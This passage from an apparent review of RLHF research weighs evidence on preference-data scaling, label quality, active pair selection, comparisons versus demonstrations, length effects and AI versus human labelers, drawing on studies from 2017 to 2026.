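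For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks (measured by R²). A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, one based on the square root of M 80.3%, and one based on M 57.1%. The experiment therefore strongly supports rapidly diminishing returns but only weakly supports the exact formula. When the judge's labels included random errors, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The square root of log M had a clearer lead with the larger proxies and error-free labels. The choice matters for long extrapolations because, between a thousand comparisons and a million, a gain proportional to log M would double, while one proportional to its square root would grow by 41%. The starting level of each curve was also fitted to the data, so the results support the formula's shape but don't test the 41% figure.

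The result is also harder to interpret because the dataset grew by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so the curve mixes the effect of more comparisons with the effect of more varied prompts. Spreading the smallest dataset's 600 comparisons over 600 prompts might have worked much better. No person labeled any of the pairs, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy.

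### Better labels in place of more labels

The same number of comparisons can also produce different results depending on their source. When Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from one forum at a time, it scored 84 on RewardBench with votes from Stack Exchange, 77 with votes from Reddit and 69 with votes from Quora.

Label errors are one reason more comparisons are needed. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, an answer that every judge prefers leads by 50 percentage points instead of 100. A slight preference is also halved, so detecting it with the same confidence takes about four times as many labels. Consistent errors are worse because collecting more labels doesn't average them out.

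Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to their training data did not improve on their initial reward model, but adding curated pairs did. To curate the pairs, people first checked a small set of labels under a written protocol. Language models then labeled similar pairs, using the checked ones as examples and concentrating on cases that the current reward model got wrong. Finally, reward models and language models screened tens of millions more pairs without human help.

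About 290,000 of the curated pairs, or 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair version of the dataset, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to outperform the best earlier open 70-billion-parameter model. Adding the discarded pairs to the training data with their labels reversed raised the best new model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were backwards.

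Careful human work accounted for much of the improvement. In a separate test, the starting reward model scored 71.0. Curation by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4. When annotators also had guidelines for each example, search engines and other tools, it reached 74.2. This test used a much stronger model than Stiennon and colleagues did in 2020, and it supports their argument that close supervision of labelers was worth its cost.

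Djuhera and colleagues reached a similar result with policies. They scored every pair in their five datasets with an independent reward model, and its scores matched only 70% to 80% of the labels in four of the datasets. They then selected pairs with clear prompts and consistent labels from all five. This mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and models trained on it did better on the main benchmarks.

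Disagreement with a reward model doesn't prove that a label is wrong, since careful human judges often disagree too. Filtering by a reward model can also remove legitimate minority preferences and build the model's biases into the data. A small curated dataset also takes more work to build than its size suggests, because developers need a large pool to select from and trustworthy human labels to guide the selection.

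### Choosing which outputs to compare

A developer could also save labels by asking only about informative pairs. The proof by Aouad and colleagues does not cover this, since it assumes that the pairs are fixed in advance. A knockout tournament illustrates what choosing pairs adaptively might add. With error-free labels, 4,950 comparisons are enough to rank 100 answers by comparing every pair once, or to find the best of 4,951 answers by advancing only the winners. The best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 4,951 is about 3.7 above it.

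In the early experiments, choosing the pairs on which reward models disagreed brought no clear benefit. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested this again on simulated robots, with a newer learning algorithm and ten runs per setting. On a task where a four-legged robot learns to walk, choosing pairs the reward model was uncertain about beat random choice, but choosing pairs that covered the widest range of behavior did not. The uncertain pairs were more often ties, yet the reward model learned more from them.

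Lee and colleagues also simulated judges with human weaknesses, such as making mistakes 10% of the time or judging a clip mostly by its end. The learning algorithms often did poorly when labels were wrong, and the effect of design choices varied with the task. *B-Pref* therefore showed that choosing which pairs to compare can help, but not that it usually does.

The newest results for language models conflict. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which a judge labels the policy's latest answers. Its selection rule favored prompts on which the policy was unsure what to write, then pairs whose two answers the policy itself scored furthest apart. The rule had no consistent advantage over random pairs, with judges ranging from a small classifier to GPT-5, and it made each round of labeling and training take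 about 20 times as long.

The rule did help in one fragile setting, training the smallest Gemma model to avoid harmful answers. With random selection, the model's average accuracy on benchmarks of general ability fell by 10 to 12 points with two of the judges. It hardly changed when the researchers used the rule to select pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs are good enough because modern language models already produce varied, informative answers, but they tested only one selection rule.

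Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for nearly the opposite rule, which is to ask about pairs that the reward model can't yet rank. If the model is certain that A is better than B but very unsure by how much, another label on that pair is wasted. Their rule scores each pair by the uncertainty in its reward difference minus the estimated size of that difference, then selects the pair with the highest score.

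They illustrate the advantage with 100 unrelated pairs, all but one of which have a clear winner. The reward difference is 1 for the clear pairs and 0.1 for the close one. A rule based only on uncertainty needs on the order of 10,000 labels, because it measures every pair as precisely as the hardest one, while the new rule needs on the order of 200. The new rule also beat earlier methods on real preference data.

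But this rule is designed to put every pair in the right order, and misordering a near-tie barely lowers quality. People are also more likely to disagree on close calls. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it, so their result is about how many labels it takes to improve accuracy and may not apply to improving the language model's answers.

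*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) measured the answers themselves. The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using a much larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro as the simulated judge. For each prompt, the Gemma model wrote 16 answers, and 100 small networks attached to a separate reward model predicted which answer in each pair the judge would prefer. The judge then compared the two answers on which these predictions varied most. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, this meant comparing "positive" with "Neutral" instead of "Positive" with "Positive sentiment", which mean the same thing.

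With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched standard training on 200,000 labels collected in advance. The tenfold saving also comes from continuously updating the reward model and policy, and from a small change to the training rule that stopped performance from collapsing. Continuous updating with random pairs already beat standard training, and choosing the pairs improved the results further. Like the 2017 experiment, this method relies on disagreement among reward models, so the earlier negative result probably came from a crude measure of disagreement. However, this has not been confirmed for language models with human judges, who are subject to fatigue and boredom in a way the Gemini-based judge was not.

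Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels chosen this way would match a billion collected in the standard way. This projection extends the curve for standard training 5,000-fold beyond their data. Even if it is right, a thousandfold reduction in labels need not mean much better answers, because on a nearly flat curve even a small gain in quality can require an enormous number of labels. Under the bare formula of Aouad and colleagues, going from a million comparisons to a billion raises the ceiling by only 22%.

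## Human judgments against human-written examples

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tested their models only against models trained to imitate Reddit users' summaries, rather than good demonstrations. Their results therefore don't show that labelers should spend their time comparing outputs instead of writing demonstrations for a model to imitate, though people often cite the early experiments as proof of this.

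The claim that judgments beat examples can therefore mean that judging is easier than writing, that comparisons beat weak references, or that comparisons beat the best demonstrations people can produce. Later experiments support these three claims to very different degrees.

### Equal hours of writing and judging

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran the missing test a year later, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained GPT-3 models to summarize books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. The model summarized a book passage by passage, then repeatedly summarized the summaries until one was left. To save labelers' time, the researchers compared training methods only on passages from the opening of each book.

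The same trained labelers wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons. They judged how good each summary was for its length, so longer summaries had little advantage. The researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter model to imitate up to about 20,000 demonstrations. They then trained the 5,000- and 10,000-demonstration versions further with reinforcement learning on roughly the same number of comparisons.

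A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly did better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. By then, extra demonstrations were helping less and less, while comparisons still improved the model.

Measuring labor in hours instead of labels favors comparisons more, because labelers made them three times as fast as demonstrations. If a comparison takes one unit of time and a demonstration takes three, 5,000 of each take 20,000 units, while 10,000 demonstrations take 30,000. The mixed approach therefore needed a third less labor even where the two methods performed equally well.

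This is the fairest of the early trials, but it covers one task, one model size and one round of reinforcement learning. Every model trained on comparisons had first been trained on thousands of demonstrations, so Wu and colleagues claimed an advantage only for a policy already past a certain level of quality.

In the same project, feedback-trained models did not write better than people when the human-written texts were good. Two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and wrote summaries of them. On average, the models' summaries got significantly lower ratings than the labelers', and only about 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7. The training method isn't the only possible cause, because mistakes also build up when a model summarizes its own summaries.

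Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, tested this again with newer models. In more than 1,000 training runs, they split budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and comparisons. They used four tasks and mainly Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and trained the models on the comparisons with DPO.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more, a larger share of comparisons usually helped. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

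Leaving out demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. A model with no fine-tuning often answered a math problem with a single word or phrase. Because DPO discourages moving far from the starting model, comparisons alone did not teach the model to work through problems in the required format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations fixed this and improved results on such benchmarks by 15% to 20%.

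The pattern matches the 2021 result, although comparisons became worthwhile much sooner. The summarization evidence is weak because the demonstrations were again Reddit users' summaries and the comparisons came from the trained labelers of the 2020 study. GPT-4o also replaced human judges for summaries and helpfulness. In mathematics, where GPT-4o produced both the demonstrations and the comparisons, the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone. Askell and colleagues also found little difference in 2021 on tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong.

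### The quality of the reference texts

Most tests against human writing use texts that researchers found rather than commissioned. The reference summaries in CNN/Daily Mail are the news sites' own highlights. XSum, another news dataset, uses the opening sentence of a BBC story as the summary and the rest as the article. A reference can therefore contain facts, such as a name or number, that are missing from its article.

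Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had crowd workers rate these references alongside the output of ten language models, and most of the models scored better. Raters judged only 37% of the XSum references faithful, meaning supported by the article. References like these also make poor examples to learn from. Putting five XSum references in the prompt of Instruct Davinci, OpenAI's best model in the test, lowered its share of faithful summaries from 97% to 77%.

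The researchers then paid six freelance writers $4 per article to write summaries of about 50 words. Each summary took roughly 12 to 15 minutes. The coherence and relevance scores in this table are on a scale from 1 to 5 and are averaged over the two datasets.

| Source of the summary | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
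| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

In a blind comparison at nearly equal length, annotators liked the freelancers' summaries and the model's equally well overall. The same model had been far ahead of the dataset's human-written summaries, so the size of its advantage over human writing depended on who had written the summaries.

Imitating such references also produces weak models. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) asked people to choose among summaries of 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles. OpenAI's model was told only to summarize each article in a set number of sentences. Its summary was the favorite for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC ones. The summary from BRIO, a leading model trained to imitate the references, was the favorite for 36% and 20%.

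This experiment compared BRIO with other models and didn't compare any system with the references. It does show that imitation can reproduce a dataset's faults. The version of BRIO trained on XSum gave very poor output for about 30% of the BBC articles, such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus" for a story about a delayed school project. The researchers replaced these summaries before the test, and BRIO still lost. Goyal and colleagues thought that a model trained on a large set of high-quality summaries might beat the prompted one.

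A win over the reference is therefore weak evidence about the training method. If the references are bad, a model can beat them after training on comparisons, after imitating better texts, or with a clear instruction. Neither team knew exactly how OpenAI had trained its model. Zhang and colleagues thought its success might come from human feedback, better summaries in the training data, or practice on many different tasks. Such models do write better summaries than the references in these news datasets, but that hardly helps in deciding between demonstrations and comparisons.

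### How much of the gain was length

Length accounted for about a third of the lead over imitation that Stiennon and colleagues measured. Later work found a much larger share in some cases. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons: judgments by human labelers in the WebGPT study, votes on Stack Exchange, and RLCD, a set of conversations with automatically generated preferences.

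To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each group. They also ran PPO without a reward model, rewarding answers only for being close to a target length. The win rates in the table are against the imitation-only model, as judged by a panel of simulated annotators.

| Comparisons | Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, standard PPO | Win rate, length reward only |
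|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward that contained no information about people's preferences reproduced almost all of the improvement over imitation. This is the strongest evidence against the view that comparisons teach a model what people value, at least when the reward model is as weak as WebGPT's, which predicted only 61.5% of the labelers' choices, compared with 50% for guessing.

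The 2% figure for WebGPT is less certain than the rest because few answers from the two models were similar in length, which left little to compare within each length group. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the share of the gain not due to length rose to 15%. These percentages describe the reward model's scores, not human judgments.

Length can't fully explain the simulated annotators' choices, though they may have favored longer answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the imitation-only model won just 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. So training for length also improved something else. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

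A longer answer can also be better. *DecipherPref* (2023) found that people favored longer news summaries, which can include more details, though the preference was less obvious for Reddit posts. Length can explain less of the 2021 book result, because labelers judged each summary relative to its length. But when an experiment compares feedback with imitation without controlling for length, we can't tell from its win rate how much the human judgments contributed.

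### A thousand good examples

If imitation looked bad because the references were weak, excellent references should make it look much better. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LIMA* by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 demonstrations, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They wrote 200 of the answers in a consistent style and took most of the rest from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction.

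Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of commercial systems on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, Claude's 46%, and that of Google's Bard 58%. Against DaVinci003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with RLHF, the figure was 65%. LIMA also beat a model trained from the same Llama base on 52,000 examples from another dataset.

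Zhou and colleagues explain this with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in its initial training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. A small set of examples should be enough for that.

The percentages include ties, which makes LIMA look better than it was. GPT-4 gave the better answer 57% of the time. The systems also had different base models, so LIMA's win over DaVinci003 may come from Llama rather than the demonstrations. The researchers wrote most of the test prompts, and they acknowledge that the people who wrote the training prompts had considerable contact with those who wrote the test prompts. The researchers did not train a version of LIMA with comparisons added, so the experiment can't show that comparisons would have been unnecessary.

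Only 13 of LIMA's thousand training examples dealt with harmful requests, and the model answered safely in 6 of 10 cases where the user had malicious intent. A small dataset can teach a general style more easily than it can cover rare situations.

*LIMA* also combines human writing with human judgment. The Stack Exchange answers were the top answers to highly rated questions, each with a score of at least 10, and the fiction came from among the most upvoted posts. Thousands of readers had thus helped select more than half the training set, much as best-of-N selects from a model's outputs. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the quality and style filters on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples lowered the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Human judgments may have contributed a good deal to LIMA by determining which examples it learned to imitate.

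The InstructGPT project provides further evidence that training on good demonstrations is very effective. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 on contractors' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors wrote most of the prompts, and customers wrote the rest. The team also trained two other copies of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a different public collection of language tasks. Labelers preferred these two models to the demonstration-trained model only 27% and 30% of the time. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted help with writing and brainstorming.

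### Feedback against model size

The InstructGPT project is also the best-known support for the claim that human feedback can matter more than model size. After the demonstrations, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used PPO to train the model against a reward model fitted to those rankings. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers.

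The hundredfold difference in size overstates how much stronger this result is than the tenfold one from 2020, because the larger model, GPT-3, had an even greater handicap. It had no fine-tuning and had learned only to continue text from the internet, whereas the larger model in 2020 had been trained for the task. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-3 summarizes an article about a handbag and then adds the question "What is the main idea of the article?" The small InstructGPT had trained on demonstrations as well as rankings, so its win can't be credited to the rankings alone.

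Comparing models of the same size better isolates the effect of the rankings. At 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT beat the original GPT-3 85% of the time and the model trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time. The rankings clearly helped, but they also took additional labor, and Ouyang and colleagues did not test whether spending the same hours on more demonstrations would have helped as much.

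In the news ratings, much of a small model's advantage over GPT-3 came from following the instruction better. Given only an instruction, an OpenAI model with about 350 million parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, scored 4.02 for coherence on CNN/Daily Mail articles. The original GPT-3, 500 times as large, scored 2.65. With five example summaries in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 3.95 for coherence and exceeded the small model's instruction-only score for relevance.

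Claim 6 therefore holds where the larger model has not been fine-tuned or has learned from a poor target. Developers no longer release assistants in either condition, so the result is weak evidence on whether feedback could make up for a tenfold difference in size between two well-trained models. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) noted that the literature still lacked a comprehensive comparison of how RLHF and supervised fine-tuning scale.

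### Does imitation only memorize?

Another argument for feedback is that it generalizes better to new situations than demonstrations do. *RLHF Deciphered* describes models trained with RLHF as generalizing impressively to new prompts but producing less varied outputs. InstructGPT could follow some instructions about computer code and in other languages, although more than 96% of its training data was in English. But the researchers checked this informally and compared it only with the original GPT-3, so this ability could have come from the demonstrations InstructGPT was also trained on.

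In 2025, Chu and colleagues summarized the argument as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", where SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning. According to *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), they compared the two methods on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, and found that SFT struggled with problems unlike those in training. *Reasoning Before Translation* also reports that RL consistently did better in its own experiments on translating legal texts.

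*MEM1* (2025) trained a model to answer several questions in one long task. The reinforcement learning version trained on tasks with two questions, while the imitation version trained on tasks with one, two or three. The scores below add up the correct answers in each task.

| Questions in the task | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 1.63 | 0.09 |
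| 16 | 1.90 | 0.00 |

The imitation model failed on tasks about twice as long as its longest training examples. The other model completed them, although its score also rose little after eight questions.

Other researchers have objected that imitation is rarely tested fairly. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues did not train on long worked solutions, and that another influential comparison used only brief training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that, with appropriate data, ordinary imitation generalizes as well as reinforcement learning or better.

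The most careful test of this objection varied the imitation models' training data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested them on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitation did worse when it had one correct solution per problem.

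That comparison was uneven, because reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem. Imitation nearly matched reinforcement learning when Hou and colleagues trained on as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. It performed equally well when they added the roughly 98,000 failed attempts, which may have helped because many of their intermediate steps were sound. The larger datasets also contained more of the rare ways of solving a problem, and the researchers believe these are what carried over to other subjects.

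Solutions from a model already trained with reinforcement learning worked better than solutions from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B. With the full number of attempts, a mixture of 90% solutions from the first model and 10% from Qwen3-14B beat reinforcement learning.

This refutes the slogan as a general rule about imitation, but it doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary. Most of the best training set came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, so the model trained by imitation was copying behavior first learned that way. People would have to write more than 100,000 solutions, including failed ones, to produce a comparable set by hand.

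The format of the answers may also explain part of the gap. On MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten choices per question, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 46%, while models trained to imitate one solution per problem scored between 1% and 21%. Since guessing would give about 10%, the lowest scores suggest that the grading program often could not read the answers.

None of these experiments on reasoning and translation directly tests human comparisons against human demonstrations. In the reasoning experiments, the model was rewarded for correct answers, and no person chose between outputs. The results suggest that a model gains from practicing on its own attempts and getting feedback from any source. That would apply to RLHF too, but only to the extent that the reward model's scores are right.

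### What people can judge but not write

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open models of that year, many of the developers at first preferred human-written examples, which give the model a target for every word. They came to share Stiennon and colleagues' objection that a model trained to imitate examples copies the weak ones along with the strong ones, and added that such a model can't write better than its best annotator.

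Comparisons avoid both limits if the model sometimes produces an answer that no annotator would have written but that people can recognize as better. The developers compare this to art, which many people can appreciate without being able to make. They attribute language models' superior writing fundamentally to RLHF, but this is their interpretation, since they did not run a matched trial with better demonstrations.

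One freelancer in the news study wrote summaries mostly in their own words but, as a judge, preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time, although the model copied much more from the articles. A model that imitated this freelancer would have learned a style the freelancer liked less. The result comes from one person and 100 pairs of summaries, but it shows that people's demonstrations don't always match their preferences.

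The claim that judging is easier than writing has held up best, although the size of the advantage depends on the task. Comparisons were three times as fast as demonstrations for passages from books, but only one and a half times as fast in the WebGPT study, where judges had to check sources. Raghavendra and colleagues found published prices of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison, so comparisons may not save money in some projects. Where checking an answer takes as long as producing one, comparisons have to be justified by quality rather than savings.

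Comparisons reliably beat weak references, but using better references, or none, can achieve much of the same improvement. The evidence does not establish that comparisons beat the best demonstrations. The closest test, on book passages, supports the narrower conclusion that once a model has a few thousand good demonstrations, the next hour of labeling is better spent on comparisons. The later budget experiments had similar results, except in mathematics, where the advantage was small. Both the book-passage test and the budget experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show which method would work better for a frontier model that already writes better than most of the people who could write its demonstrations.

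## Human labels against labels from AI models

The early experiments used simulated judges in place of people to save money or make measurement easier. For tasks with no score of their own, such as summarizing a post, researchers assumed that a person had to judge. Developers now get many comparisons from AI models. The findings about human comparisons apply to this newer training only if a reward model learns much the same things from AI labels as from human ones. The eighth claim, that labelers reward shortcuts unless researchers manage them closely, also needs testing on AI labelers.

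### AI labels on the Reddit posts

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced AI feedback in 2022 with Constitutional AI, named after its written list of principles. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as an influential example of two-stage training. In the first stage, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using the principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices help train a reward model. People still compared answers for helpfulness, while the AI labels covered harmlessness.

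*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compares the same training run with human labels and with AI labels, which Bai and colleagues had not done. The Google team used the Reddit comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 study and two sets of Anthropic comparisons, one for helpful and one for harmless conversation. For each task, the team trained one reward model on the original human choices and another on the choices of PaLM 2 Large, a Google model. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2 with reinforcement learning.

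Three human raters assessed each of about 2,000 sets of answers. They ranked the answers in each set by quality, except in the harmlessness task, where they marked each answer as harmless or harmful. In the table, agreement is the share of pairs on which PaLM 2 Large and the human labeler made the same choice.

| | Summaries | Helpful conversation | Harmless conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between AI and human labels | 78% | 69% | 72% |
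| Reward-model accuracy, human labels | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| Reward-model accuracy, AI labels | 74% | 68% | 70% |
| Policy trained with human labels | Beats starting model 73% of the time | Beats starting model 64% of the time | 76% of answers harmless |
| Policy trained with AI labels | Beats starting model 71% of the time | Beats starting model 63% of the time | 88% of answers harmless |

In direct comparisons, raters preferred the policy trained with AI labels to the one trained with human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful answers. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. On harmlessness, the policy trained with AI labels did clearly better, and the starting model scored only 64%.

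Summary length accounted for more than half of both policies' lead over the starting model. Correcting for length lowered the win rates to 59% with AI labels and 61% with human labels, so the two sources of labels remained about equal.

AI judgment influenced even the policy trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues chose the final version of each policy partly by asking a language model which version beat the starting model, before any rater saw the policies' output. The experiment also used small policies and short texts that a rater can check in a minute or two. Within those limits, it is good evidence that preference labels don't have to come from people.

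### What 70% agreement does to a reward model

At an agreement rate of 70%, the harm to a reward model depends on whether the disagreements are random.

If an AI labeler disagrees with people at random, a reward model needs more labels, just as it does when people make random errors. If the labeler flips 30% of a person's choices at random, an answer that people prefer 90% of the time still wins 66% of its comparisons. The reward gap between the two answers in the Bradley-Terry model shrinks from 2.2 to 0.7, and detecting a slight preference takes about six times as many labels.

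Now suppose the labeler always picks the longer answer, and people prefer the shorter one in 30% of pairs. Agreement is again 70%, but more labels don't help, and disagreement can rise well above 30% as the policy's answers grow longer. An agreement rate measured before training does not predict this increase.

Human labels contain errors too, so an AI labeler that agrees with people 70% of the time can be right more often than that. In the 2020 study, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time and with labelers 77% of the time. If two people each independently pick the better summary 85% of the time, they agree about 75% of the time. An AI labeler that agrees with either of them 70% of the time, and whose errors are also independent, picks the better summary about 78% of the time. The developer would then need only about 1.6 times as many AI labels as human ones to get the same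 information.

Experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that AI labels can train good policies even when they often differ from human labels. On conversations, the AI labels agreed with human labels about 70% of the time, and the policies trained on them did at least as well as those trained on human labels. When the smallest PaLM 2 labeled summaries, it agreed with people only 63% of the time, but raters still preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68% of the time, or 59% at equal length.

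Higher agreement seemed to help. The team trained two policies on labels from prompts with different agreement rates, and the policy with the higher-agreement labels won significantly more often. However, its reward model was less accurate on held-out human choices, at 74% against 78% for the other. Two policies are too few to establish a rule, but the result is a reason not to treat a reward model's accuracy as a measure of its usefulness.

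### Easy pairs and contested pairs

The 78% agreement on summaries was measured only on pairs where the human labeler was highly confident. Lee and colleagues compared it with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in 2020 and concluded that the AI labeler did well, but the human figures were not limited to such pairs. AI labels could match people less often on pairs that people find hard.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at where disagreements occur by comparing an open reward model with 435 million parameters before and after it trained on 160,800 of Anthropic's human comparisons. Training raised the model's agreement with the human labels from 57% to 74%. In the other 26% of pairs, it still gave the rejected answer a higher score, even though it had trained on those labels. In 8% of pairs, its scores matched the human label before training but not afterwards.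 The abstract ties the 26% to the parts of the data where an AI labeler disagreed with people, but the results give it as a share of all pairs.

Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo mark every answer for helpfulness and harmlessness, and they derived its preferences from those marks. The marks favored neither answer in 73% of pairs. In the rest, GPT-4 Turbo's preference matched the human label 86% of the time when the reward model had agreed with people both before and after training, but only 34% of the time when the reward model had disagreed both times.

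If GPT-4 Turbo had a preference equally often in every group of pairs, its overall agreement with people would be about 70%. That average would combine close agreement on many pairs with regular disagreement on a minority, which is very different from flipping labels at random.

It is harder to say who was right about the disputed pairs. Two separately trained models tended to reject the same human labels, and one explanation is that many of those labels were careless. When the team checked, the two answers were often indistinguishable. Another explanation is that both models had learned similar assumptions from similar text, but Revel and colleagues could not test this without access to that text. The 26% also comes from one small reward model, and a larger one might have fitted the human labels more closely.

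Training on human labels corrected some of the reward model's preferences. Before training, the model scored harmless answers 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, other features being equal. Afterwards, it scored them 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81.

### Managing an AI labeler

In 2019 OpenAI's labelers rewarded summaries that copied sentences, and in 2020 the researchers improved the labeling through training, feedback and closer contact with labelers. AI labelers also take shortcuts, such as choosing a summary by its position. When Lee and colleagues showed the smallest PaLM 2 the same two summaries in both orders, it picked the same position both times in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. PaLM 2 Large did so in 18% of pairs and mostly picked the first.

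The remedy was to average the two results. A labeler swayed only by position then produces a near-tie, which carries little information but doesn't reward anything the policy could exploit. Averaging can't remove preferences for length or a cheerful tone, because an answer keeps its length and tone when the order changes.

Changing the labeling prompt sometimes raised PaLM 2 Large's agreement with human labels and sometimes lowered it. Asking the model to explain its reasoning before choosing between summaries raised agreement from 76.1% to 77.5%, and a detailed description of a good summary helped about as much. But adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. The team checked each prompt against 3,000 to 4,000 human labels per task, so training without human labels still depended on people to tune the labeler.

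A prompt can also change how strict the labeler is. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognize unsound research proposals, using expert judgments as one of its standards. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3, an older open model with 70 billion parameters, accepted every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the weak ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the weak proposals but accepted only 74.4% of the sound ones. Training labels produced with the first prompt would reward almost every proposal, including most of the weak ones.

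Claim 8 therefore still holds in that AI labelers also reward shortcuts and need supervision. The supervision has to be different, though, because an AI labeler doesn't tire or hurry to finish a batch, but one badly chosen prompt affects every label it produces.

### Research proposals

Summaries are easy to check against a post. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI judges on something harder to check, proposals for AI safety research. No program can grade these proposals, and it may take years to find out whether they were worthwhile. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

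At first, the researchers' preferences between two proposals matched their colleagues' 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Discussion alone did not help, and agreement afterwards was 49%. It reached 68% only for judgments made after discussion in which the researcher also reported strong confidence, based on 65 comparisons. Some of the early disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading the text. Close management matters for expert labelers too, and here it included discarding most of their labels.

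For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. A more common measure of agreement gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. The other models scored about 41% or higher, and none was clearly better than guessing.

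With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Guessing would often give a score between 40% and 60%, so a result slightly under 50% needn't mean that a model prefers bad proposals. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general agentic benchmarks but scored near chance here. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap with people.

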